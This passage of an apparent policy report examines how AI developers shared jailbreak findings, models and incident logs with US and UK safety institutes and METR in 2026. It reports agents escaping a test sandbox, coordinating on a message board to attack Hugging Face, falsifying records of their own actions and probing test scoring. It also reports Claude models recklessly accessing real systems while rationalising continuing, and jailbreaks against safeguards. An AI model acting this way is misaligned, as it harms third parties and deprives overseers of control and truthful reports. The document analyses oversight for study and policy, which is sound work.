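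Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about the Mythos models because large banks planned to use them, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, made the call himself. Amazon told Fox Business only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. It is therefore unclear whether Amazon volunteered the information or was asked for it.

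The Amazon researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested on the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had only gotten Fable 5 to do routine defensive work that it otherwise blocked as a precaution.

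Administration officials took the report much more seriously. They claimed, according to Fox Business, that the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. A cybersecurity chief executive told Fortune that the research was defensive and that the method was not a jailbreak (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) reports that nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

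Anthropic itself had published a finding that looked at least as worrying. Before the launch, AISI tested the hacking ability of early versions of Mythos 5 and the strength of the final version of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the models, reproduces AISI's conclusions on both.

AISI found Mythos 5 about as capable at hacking as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 finished "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, in six of ten attempts. Neither it nor any other model finished "Doing Life", a new simulation that adds some basic defences.

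AISI's testers took a few hours to develop a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked on single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI called the results interim and warned that the testing window had been short, and that the time its testers needed was not a measure of how Fable 5 compared with other models.

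Anthropic said in its launch announcement that AISI had made progress toward a universal jailbreak. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, posted much the same on X that day. When the order came, SiliconANGLE reported that people connected it with AISI's work. It added that the link was unclear and that the Wall Street Journal had pointed to Amazon.

Three days before the order, Anthropic disclosed that AISI had partial success against its safeguards, and the government reacted to something else. Officials who had read about AISI's progress may have been more willing to believe Amazon. But nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic would have avoided the order by keeping quiet about AISI's results.

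Amazon's part matters to the decision rule above because *d*, the chance that the government learns of a problem anyway, depends on everyone who can test a model, including customers, investors and cloud providers. Fox Business mentions five other companies that tested the release. A developer that understood this would gain less by keeping a jailbreak from CAISI, because someone else could soon report it in less flattering terms.

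The same reasoning doesn't apply to most internal findings. Outsiders can discover a jailbreak in a model that is on sale, but they can't easily discover that an unreleased model deceived the developer's staff, so *d* stays low for findings of that kind whatever Amazon does.

### Two accounts of the same day

Much of the public information about the 12 June discussions comes from unnamed people on either side, mainly through Fox Business and Politico, whose reporting Bracy summarises. The rest comes from Anthropic's statements and posts by David Sacks.

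| Point in dispute | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly the company responded | It said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
| What officials asked for | A fix for Fable 5 or its withdrawal, which Amodei declined | Withdrawal within 90 minutes; the company never refused to fix a problem |
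| What evidence they offered | Amazon's findings, which they considered proof | No details in the first call, only spoken evidence later, and no specifics in the letter |
| Why the order followed | It was a "last resort" after hours of begging for cooperation | Officials misunderstood a minor flaw |

The accounts conflict less than they seem to. If officials wanted the model offline within 90 minutes, Amodei could have refused that while offering to fix whatever was wrong, leaving officials to remember the refusal and Anthropic the offer. Neither side claims Anthropic withdrew the model before the letter arrived.

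Developers would draw opposite lessons from the two versions. In the administration's version, the company's response caused the order, so a developer that calls back quickly with a plan has little to fear from admitting a flaw. In Anthropic's version, a flaw that rival models shared led officials to shut down a product that the company described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A developer that believed this would hesitate to report any flaw, even a small one.

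There was no agreed scale for how severe a jailbreak has to be before a government should act. A source told Axios that such a scale might have made the controls unnecessary (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, from Axios). Without one, a developer that finds a minor jailbreak can't predict whether officials will treat it as minor.

Critics with quite different politics called the whole process ad hoc. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, complained of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office, senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and said it gave companies more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. Such unpredictability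 gives developers a reason to estimate *q* on the high side.

### Kessler's testimony and CAISI's position

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, answered questions about the order at a House budget hearing in July, which S&P Global (2026) reported.

Kessler said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but Commerce doesn't need their formal sign-off to send an "is informed" letter. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, therefore had no formal say in the order against Anthropic.

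Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about Jassy's reported call to the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done that analysis itself, he said that another part of Commerce handles assessments, and he named CAISI.

His answer left open whether CAISI had examined Amazon's method before 12 June. If it had, the institute to which developers voluntarily give access to their models had helped to justify taking one off the market. Developers who worry that CAISI will pass on what it learns could then cite this case, although the information would have moved only between two offices of the same department. If CAISI had not examined the method, Commerce acted without waiting for its own experts. In that case, more candor with CAISI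 might have helped Anthropic, because officials could have consulted colleagues who knew more about its models.

The second reading fits better with what happened next. During the negotiations, CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of a government opinion, and it had a clear incentive to quote the most favorable part. But if CAISI did think well of the original safeguards, its assessment is unlikely to have been the reason for the order.

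A developer's dealings with CAISI can end in export controls without any intelligence agency being involved, so removing the NSA from every test would not prevent that outcome. Commerce Secretary Lutnick oversees both CAISI and the export-control office, and his name was on the letter to Anthropic.

Kessler also gave developers a reason to take part in testing. Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation and asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the nominally voluntary path in the executive order. In the decision rule, this is a penalty, *S*, for not taking part. It mainly punishes developers that refuse to give access and does little about selective reporting.

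### What Anthropic promised afterwards

Before the launch, Anthropic had tested its safeguards with two governments and published unflattering results, but it still lost its main new product for almost three weeks. The timing was bad because the company had just filed for a share offering.

It nevertheless responded by offering the government more. On the day the controls ended, it announced four commitments:

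- **Earlier access.** Selected government partners will get expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the testers.
- **Faster reporting.** When Anthropic identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify officials and share the new safeguards it builds. The government will also see its reports on threats before publication.
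- **Joint research.** Dedicated Anthropic teams will work on shared priorities, and the company will provide computing power for government tests.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

The promise of faster reporting is the most relevant to candor because it covers problems the company discovers itself. But Anthropic still decides which jailbreaks are "significant", and the promise does not cover logs or models that misbehave without being misused. The commitments therefore mostly expand disclosure of problems that outsiders could have found anyway.

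Anthropic's commitments were also not entirely a free choice. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which allowed the partial restoration, had mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for assessing models' security, and a company negotiating for the return of its product has an incentive to promise a lot. Anthropic says the list combines existing work with new proposals, so some of it would probably have happened without the order.

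Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. If the method was as minor as Anthropic maintains, the fix disrupts customers' work while making them little safer.

Developers could report minor jailbreaks with less fear of losing their models if officials accepted a severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale is based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's method would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work.

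In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". It objected to how officials had used their power, not to the power itself, and its later promises are consistent with that position.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

In late June, the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of science policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked a developer to restrict a model before launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

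OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 when Anthropic's models went offline, and had let the White House preview what the model could do. Its early openness therefore can't have been a response to the order against Anthropic. Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman that week because he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of government had tested and approved the model.

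OpenAI showed officials a powerful model and they asked it to hold the model back, which is discouraging for a developer deciding whether to disclose. But the request harmed OpenAI much less than the order harmed Anthropic. OpenAI knew about the limit before any customer depended on GPT-5.6, and Altman told staff he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. He also wrote that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

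The wide release went ahead after negotiations, and Altman told CNBC that the process had been "very productive". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision to release. Altman's praise is weak evidence of what he thought, because he expected to go through the process again with the same officials.

The comparison with Anthropic suggests that showing a model's abilities early can lead to a planned delay instead of a sudden shutdown, but the evidence is weak because Anthropic had also cooperated before its launch. The main difference may be that officials decided on GPT-5.6 before it went on sale and on Fable 5 afterwards.

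### Whether anyone disclosed less

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised other developers to evaluate whether they needed controls for determining their users' nationality. A developer that could tell American users from foreign ones would at least not have to switch off a model for everyone. This would reduce *C*, the cost of government action, without changing what the developer tells an institute.

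No developer appears to have said that it told CAISI or AISI less because of the order, and the public evidence suggests the opposite. Anthropic promised earlier access and faster reports, and OpenAI previewed its model for the White House. The safety documents for GPT-5.6 also listed vulnerabilities that AISI had found, so OpenAI was still willing to publish such findings after the order against Anthropic.

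These signs are weak evidence about internal findings, which a company could share less freely without anyone noticing. The order may also have made developers warier of one another. Anthropic's trouble began with a business partner that had access to its model, so a cautious company might now give partners less time with a new release, or ask them to report problems to it before contacting a cabinet secretary. Governments would then get fewer independent warnings like Amazon's.

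The order also showed that Washington can directly cut off a foreign institute's access to a model. It barred all foreign nationals, which on its face included AISI's British testers, and Al Carns, a former British defence minister, complained that researchers in Britain had lost access to a model they were studying. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI did test Mythos 5, even though the US government had limited it to selected American organisations, but did not get access to its successor, Mythos 5.1, before release.

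## The models held back from Britain's institute, September and October 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it beforehand. At about the same time, OpenAI gave AISI its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before releasing it. AISI's links to GCHQ were the same for both companies, so they are unlikely to explain why only Anthropic held back. The evidence suggests that the US government was the reason, though much of it comes from unnamed people.

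### What AISI missed

The Financial Times was the first to report, in the second week of September, that Anthropic had skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1. It called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was an overstatement because AISI had also not tested Claude 3 in 2024 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 before they launched. But Anthropic had let AISI test the two previous Mythos models.

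The newspaper did not name its sources. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, has since acknowledged the lack of access.

British testers could use the public version, Fable 5.1, like any other customer. But they would have learned little about the underlying model's hacking ability, because Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, passes risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5.1 is far more capable. In Anthropic's test based on flaws in the Firefox browser, it built a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5.

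Some outsiders did get early access. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and could read its reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let it interview an employee. Three private organisations attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's accounts of these tests mention neither AISI nor CAISI.

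Anthropic shared internal findings with METR, which had no known intelligence tie, and withheld the model from Britain's institute, which had one. This is consistent with the worry about intelligence ties, but METR is also American and private, and either difference could explain Anthropic's choice.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is a better comparison because it is foreign and governmental but not an intelligence service. It began testing the older Mythos 5 that same week, after months of talks, and it had no access to Mythos 5.1 either. AISI, which has ties to GCHQ that ENISA lacks, had tested Mythos 5 before the model's launch in June. AISI's greater experience may explain its head start, but its ties evidently didn't put it behind ENISA.

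### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. ONCD had already helped persuade OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

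The American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners. A model that finds flaws in widely used software gives its first users a head start, and American agencies could use that time to repair their own networks. That would justify delaying AISI's access, but not denying it permanently.

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies launched all three on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. If the request was meant to stop AISI from testing them before release, ONCD must have made it before 22 September.

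The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its decision. AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Narayan said publicly the next day that AISI would keep its early access and that Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure it. Representatives for President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the reversal, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

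Neither government appears to have published the terms. AISI may now be able to test models at the same time as American agencies, or it may still have to wait for them to finish.

### Why Anthropic held back

Pressure from Washington is the best-supported explanation. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model and that it was coordinating with the US government to reach more partners at home and abroad. That statement is the strongest evidence on the record, and it predates Politico's story by more than three weeks. It shows that Washington had some say in who got the model, but not that officials had told Anthropic to exclude AISI. AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic limited that model to selected American organisations too.

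Butcher writes that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic had already restricted the model when it launched on September 1. Either the White House made its request earlier than Butcher suggests, or Anthropic restricted the model before anyone asked.

The senior official told Politico that American review came first for "every new frontier model", which suggests an older request. GPT-6 Astra fits this account if American agencies had finished with it before AISI began, but nobody has reported which government tested it first.

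**Fear of another export-control order** could explain why Anthropic was more cautious than OpenAI. Anthropic had lost two models to such an order in June and was preparing to go public, so both *q*, the chance of government action, and *C*, its cost, would have looked high in the decision rule above. Such a company might withhold a model from Britain's institute without being asked. No source, named or unnamed, has given this as Anthropic's reason, so it remains an inference. It is also hard to separate from direct pressure, because the June order showed what could happen to a company that refused a request.

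Ordinary commercial caution is a weaker explanation, because Anthropic had already trusted AISI with unprotected models and descriptions of its safeguards, and it was willing to give METR detailed information about this model.

A recent safety incident is a more plausible reason. In August, AISI reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions during its hacking tests, 17 of them in tests of Mythos 5. Ticong reports that Anthropic then paused some outside hacking evaluations and tightened its controls. If the pause covered AISI, it could explain the missing tests without any government pressure. The private firms' work shows that Anthropic didn't stop all outside testing, but those firms were attacking the version with safeguards. Anthropic has not explained its decision.

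Anthropic might also have wanted to avoid another embarrassing report from AISI, but it published unflattering results of its own. In one simulation, for example, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

Distrust of GCHQ is the least supported explanation. No account of the decision, including those from unnamed officials, gives it as a reason. The timing also doesn't fit well, because Adam Beaumont, the former GCHQ official who led AISI in December 2025, was no longer its director. In May, companies had reportedly worried that long American reviews would stop them from sharing models with allied countries, so they seem to have wanted to keep sharing.

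### How rivalry between states can reduce disclosure

An intelligence tie could reduce what a developer shares even if the developer doesn't object to the tie. Suppose an American company plans to give AISI a model that is unusually good at hacking. AISI would learn which defences the model can defeat, and its findings inform Britain's national security agencies, as the British government said in 2025. One of those agencies, GCHQ, protects British networks but also spies abroad. An official in Washington could see the safety test as a way for a foreign intelligence service to learn about American technology, and perhaps about weaknesses in American systems. The official might then ask the company to wait, and the company might comply.

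Any leak of this kind would probably involve knowledge about the model more than the model itself, because AISI has generally tested models without holding their weights. AISI can still learn how to get past the safeguards, or which attacks the model carries out well, and that knowledge is valuable to an intelligence service.

A model might be easier to steal from its developer than from AISI, and withholding it from AISI would not prevent such a theft. Geoffrey Irving, by then a former chief scientist of AISI, told the Guardian in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

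This argument only partly fits Britain. Britain and the United States already exchange intelligence through Five Eyes, so GCHQ is a much less worrying recipient than a rival's intelligence service. The American official's stated reason, "Because they're American companies", would apply equally to a foreign institute with no intelligence ties. The treatment of ENISA also suggests that nationality mattered more than intelligence ties. The argument would be stronger for an institute in a country that Washington trusts less.

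Rivalry between states also limits what an institute can achieve by reassuring developers. Even if AISI promised Anthropic that it would never pass a finding to GCHQ, and Anthropic believed it, the US government might still ask the company to withhold the model. The two governments would then have to settle the matter between themselves. This seems to have happened in October, when a minister's lobbying, rather than a new assurance to the companies, reportedly caused the reversal.

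### Whether Britain can count on access

British officials saw Anthropic's decision as part of a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies, according to the Financial Times. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

Keegan McBride, who directs science and technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the decision "just the start of what is to come" and wrote that any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "is unserious". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that needs early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

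The reversal a month later shows that Britain could still negotiate, so the trend may be less one-sided than McBride implied. But Narayan sounded cautious. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, though he said a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

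It is hard to tell whether AISI has received the promised access. Neither the institute nor any developer appears to have named a model that AISI tested before release between the reversal and early December.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it first? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | AISI's director |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes | Cabinet Office spokesperson |
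| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Politico's unnamed sources |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Unclear | No known public statement |

The Cabinet Office's statement on GPT-6 Astra appears in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Mythos 5.2 was the clearest test of the new arrangement, because it was Anthropic's first Mythos model after the reversal. Organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply to use it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's safety document, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR assessed the model's capabilities. But METR had also assessed Mythos 5.1, so its involvement doesn't indicate whether AISI was involved.

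XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) is one sign that AISI had tested some newer models by late October. It describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because of awareness that they were being tested. AISI could have run those tests after the models were on sale.

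Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called AISI's exclusion a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that the institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If American agencies go first and AISI gets less time, it may find dangerous flaws only after release. Fixing them then would still be worthwhile, but customers would already have been exposed.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law would have had limited force here, because Parliament could not easily impose a condition of sale on Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic was not offering it to British customers. If a law did cover the model, Anthropic could have faced a British order to hand it over and an American request to withhold it.

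Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech and suggested the country might get earlier access if it were not "the global leader in censorship". The official who explained the request to Politico did not mention speech, and Britain regained access without any reported change to its speech laws.

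## Logs and internal findings after the agent break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them traded messages on a shared board and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Within a month, Anthropic and AISI each reported that Anthropic's models had also acted without permission on the live internet during tests.

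Outsiders needed logs and internal findings to understand these incidents, because they could not have learned much from access to a finished model. The fullest disclosure on record went to METR, the private American evaluator that also tested Mythos 5.1.

### Who learned what, and when

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking only after someone had notified the FBI. The US government therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI could have reported it.

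OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI says in its technical report that it found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July and told Hugging Face that day.

| Recipient | OpenAI's incident | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Affected organisations | 20 July | From 27 July |
| The public | 21 July, with much more on 5 and 26 August | 30 July, with a fourth incident in September |
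| METR | Agreement on 29 July | In talks by 30 July, agreement announced in September |
| CAISI, the NSA and AISI | No known date | No known date |

OpenAI's (2026) announcement of 21 July does not mention notifying CAISI, the NSA or AISI. In its later account of the response, the company lists its outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and the maker of the software its agents had exploited, but no government body. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the incident under the state laws in force.

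OpenAI could have briefed the institutes privately, so none of this proves that it told them nothing. Sam Altman was in Washington in the last week of July to push for a quick release of OpenAI's latest model, which gave him a reason both to explain the break-in to officials and to play it down. On 4 August, the White House held private talks with developers about its unpublished testing framework, after several incidents in which models appeared to have gone rogue, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Nobody has reported whether the companies discussed their logs at those talks.

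Officials had halted CAISI's public reports and told it to stay out of meetings with other agencies, according to CNN reporting carried by KEYT. So a developer could have been quite open with the White House that summer while CAISI learned little.

OpenAI's leaders also lacked information that their staff had. In late May, one internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff linked it to the board but advised that the test could continue. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An institute that relied on those leaders would have received no warning in June, even if the leaders were willing to share information.

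The public account also grew in stages. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its models had been trying to get test answers and did not mention the message board. At a security conference on 5 August, its executives described the agents' earlier messages (Fortune, 2026). METR and Redwood later found that most of the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored more than to get the answers. OpenAI probably didn't know all of this in July, since its investigation was still under way in August.

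### What OpenAI gave METR

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

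The first set of records was much smaller. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. It then invited the investigators back twice to deal with gaps in the data. For the last visit, it added 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. It found these with a simple search for agents that used the board.

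To check whether this larger set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. An institute that receives only a developer's summary has no comparable way to find out what the developer left out.

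OpenAI set several limits:

- **Dates.** The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' first messages in May and their attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.
- **Questions.** The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.
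- **The model.** They could not run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model, citing intellectual property.

The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. That is reassuring about the questions they were allowed to ask, but the excluded questions were probably more embarrassing for OpenAI, and an AI institute would want answers to them.

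A developer could hand over complete logs in good faith and still give an institute an inaccurate picture. In at least 96 transcripts, the agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. The investigators described the cases they found as small and obvious experiments, but could not rule out subtler ones. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although agents running on that model had joined the attack.

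### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start checking its own tests on 23 July. The next day, it found three incidents in a search of 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left them connected, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

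Anthropic's disclosure was more impressive than OpenAI's in one respect. Hugging Face had already made its break-in public and was investigating, so OpenAI could not have expected to keep its role secret for long. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach on 27 July, however, had not noticed anything. The chance that the government would learn of the incidents anyway (*d* in the decision rule above) was low, and Anthropic still published them within a week. OpenAI had just admitted to something worse, which gave Anthropic some protection from criticism.

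Anthropic's announcement does not mention telling a government institute first. The company's June promise to report faster did not clearly apply, since nobody had misused these models.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while it was assembling transcripts for METR. Its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access, including one from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The company thus learned something about its own models by preparing to show its records to an outsider, which is a benefit of disclosure (*B* in the decision rule) that doesn't depend on what the outsider finds.

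In its September review, Anthropic also corrected its July account, which had blamed operational failures more than the models and said the models had believed they were in a simulation. After more analysis, the company concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. The most worrying case involved Mythos 5, which mostly carried on in reruns even when Anthropic made it clearer that the targets were real.

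Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims in July, and that it did so partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. An institute that had received only the July summary would have underestimated the problem. With the transcripts, it could have questioned Anthropic's interpretation.

Anthropic's terms for METR's investigation of all four incidents look broader than those OpenAI had set. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. This is Anthropic's description of the terms, so it shows what Anthropic has promised METR more than what METR has received.

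### What AISI found for itself

On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's own hacking tests. The model was supposed to have internet access in those tests, unlike in Anthropic's incidents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

AISI did not need Anthropic's candor to learn this, because it ran the tests itself. Anthropic planned to study the transcripts afterwards, so the developer was learning from the institute. An institute can therefore partly make up for a developer's reluctance to share logs by testing a model without its safeguards. But these tests can't show what the model did during training or inside the company, which is where OpenAI's agents first learned to leave each other messages.

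Publishing the report may also have cost AISI access, if Anthropic's pause in outside hacking tests afterwards covered the institute.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had been reading Anthropic's unpublished material for months before the break-ins. For a March review, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developer. In May, METR (2026) used other non-public material to review Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it.

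METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model acting against its developer's intentions. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

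Unpublished examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version omits the examples, so readers know that they counted against Anthropic but can't judge how serious they were.

Anthropic showed an outsider material that weakened its own argument, and the outsider was free to publish an unfavourable conclusion. This is some of the best evidence of candor in any of the cases. Nobody has said publicly that Anthropic gave CAISI or AISI the same examples.

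### Why METR may have seen more

METR probably saw more about these incidents than the institutes did, though the public record can't confirm it. METR received raw reasoning from more than a thousand agents. The closest known disclosure to an institute is the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, which AISI's testers could read in 2025. But METR publishes its terms and describes what it received, whereas AISI often reports in private, the NSA's assessments are classified, and CAISI had orders to keep quiet. The institutes could therefore hold the same transcripts without outsiders knowing.

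METR's lack of an intelligence tie could be the reason, but the amount the companies published is evidence against this. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack hour by hour, and Anthropic released the transcript of its most worrying run. The NSA and GCHQ can read both. A company mainly worried about intelligence agencies would not have published so much about how its models hack. The worry might still apply to the transcripts the companies kept private, although Anthropic said in July that it was withholding its others to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

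METR also has no power to restrict exports, withhold contracts or take developers to court, whereas CAISI shares a department with the office that had forced Anthropic's models offline in June. Anthropic's treatment of Congress suggests that power and publicity matter even without an intelligence tie. Anthropic withheld information that members of Congress had requested about its incidents, while promising METR wide access. In a follow-up letter published by Representative Casar's office, the members called Anthropic's "unwillingness" to provide the information "deeply concerning". They also asked it to publish METR's findings in full.

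However, the lawmakers had not signed a contract like METR's, so the contract's terms may matter as much as METR's lack of power. OpenAI decided which questions the investigators could answer, kept them on its premises and could cut non-public information from their report. Few governments would let a company edit an official assessment this way. A developer that gives the same logs to an institute has less control over who reads them afterwards.

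After a public scandal, a published report by an outside group such as METR also helps a developer persuade customers that it is taking the problem seriously. A secret tester can't offer this benefit, because a classified briefing to the NSA would not reassure customers even if the NSA were entirely satisfied.

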